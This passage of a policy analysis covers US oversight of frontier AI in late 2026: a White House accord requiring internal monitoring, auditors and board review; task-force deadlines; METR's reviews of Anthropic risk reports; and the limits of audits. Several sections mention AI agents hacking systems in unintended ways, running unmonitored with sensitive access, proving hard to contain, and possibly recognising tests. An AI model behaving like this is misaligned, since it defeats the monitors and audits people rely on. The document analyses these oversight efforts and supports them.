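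In the November elections, Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027. The bill had no known vote by early December and expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The election result gives Trahan's party control of the schedule, but preemption divided supporters of AI safety as well as the parties, and Trump has made it a central demand.

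### The accord of 29 September

While the bill was pending, the White House made an agreement directly with the companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the government now lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

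- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

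The companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, evidently in response to that summer's break-ins. The first layer starts during training, well before the government's voluntary review of finished models. But as Mascellino describes the accord, all the reports stay inside the company, so neither officials nor the public would learn anything about a training run from any of the four layers.

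The accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, which leaves room for a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's.

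A company that breaks a public promise can face embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it deceived customers or investors. Those pressures are weaker when nobody outside the company can see the breach. The accord is most likely to work through the board committee, because directors have legal duties to shareholders and will find it awkward to ignore an auditor's written warning.

### The task force and its dates

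The administration also set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual uses; and the control of models and accountability for them. Their evaluation could restore some of the infrastructure risk analysis that lapsed with Biden's order, though as a single report rather than a yearly assessment of each sector.

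The accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
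| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Companies have 28 days to hire an auditor and another month to adopt the standards the auditor would check them against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it will probably have no audit to read. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The word "aim" in the last line makes the board review a weaker commitment than the others. The same word appears in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

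Even so, the accord would put auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so the auditors' work will depend heavily on how precise those are. An auditor can check whether "software records and screens every command that an agent runs on the training cluster", but there is almost nothing to check in "staff monitor agents appropriately".

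### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do, has the longest public record of reviewing a developer's claims about risk. Its reviews give some idea of what the new auditors might achieve.

METR began with a pilot at Anthropic in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the public draft of its report and an unredacted one. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 using confidential material from Anthropic, public evidence, and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated assessment of another Anthropic report, and expected the company to revise its public text to match.

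Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much longer. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it has 186 pages, and its three subjects are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The report covers the period up to 15 July and includes models that only Anthropic's staff could use. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

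On 20 October, METR published its review of that estimate, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

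METR's judgement was not an approval of Anthropic's safety work, though a reader who saw only the headline might take it as one. If a model is safe because it is weak, the next model may not be safe. METR published its judgement 97 days after the date it covered, long enough for a stronger model to appear.

The review also shows why access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No outside reader could have discovered this. The public report was still candid about some lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists some of them, including one case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

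### What an audit can and cannot establish

An auditor's conclusions are most reliable when they come from checking records. Suppose a company promises that software will screen everything its AI agents do. If the auditor picks 500 logged sessions at random and finds that the software screened all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 0.6% of the logged sessions. But agents that ran without logging would not be in the sample. To find those, the auditor would have to compare the logs with a separate source, such as records of which chips were busy.

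It is much harder to establish that a model has no dangerous aims, because the evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests. A clean report is worth only as much as the auditor's chance of finding a problem. Say that one developer in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that auditors find such flaws 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a developer has the flaw falls from 10% to:

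0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If auditors find only 20% of the flaws, the chance falls only to about 8%. A board or regulator that relaxed after such an audit would be worse off than before. METR's doubts about detecting a higher risk suggest that this danger of false assurance is real. The best protection is for auditors to state, as METR did, how likely they would have been to notice a problem.

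Independence is also a problem because a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that is too strict may lose the next contract, and credit-rating agencies faced the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The accord requires an "independent" auditor, but the published descriptions do not include a test of independence. The FRONTIER Act would forbid financial ties between developers and their compliance auditors, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence or order an extra assessment to check the verifier's findings.

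The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The argument for immunity is that no small organisation could survive a claim for billions of dollars, so none would take the job without it. The drawback is that a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

The government could do the assessments itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares private and government assessors on speed and independence while examining OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Private groups can usually hire specialists faster and pay them more, while government testers do not depend on company fees. The two could also check each other's work. For example, CAISI could repeat a sample of a verifier's tests each year, which the FRONTIER Act would allow even though it does not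 name the center.

### Models that stay inside the company

Such checks matter most for models that no customer uses. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

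These are employees' opinions as relayed by a news outlet, and they do not show how dangerous the models are. But they weaken an assumption behind much of the existing oversight, that a frontier model will reach the public within months of its training. For example, the government's 30-day review starts when a developer plans to give a model to its partners, so a company that never shares its model has no reason to ask for a review.

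Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers but does not prevent theft. It may also increase the other risks of internal use if the company relies on the model to write code and train its successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

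Outsiders can examine such models if companies let them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where noted, the information redacted from the report was not important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers can tell whether the redactions affected the conclusions without seeing the confidential information.

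The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to provide this kind of access, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The accord has no compute threshold and its controls apply during training, so it could cover every model that the six companies keep to themselves. Their roadmaps, due on 31 December, are their first opportunity to say whether it will.
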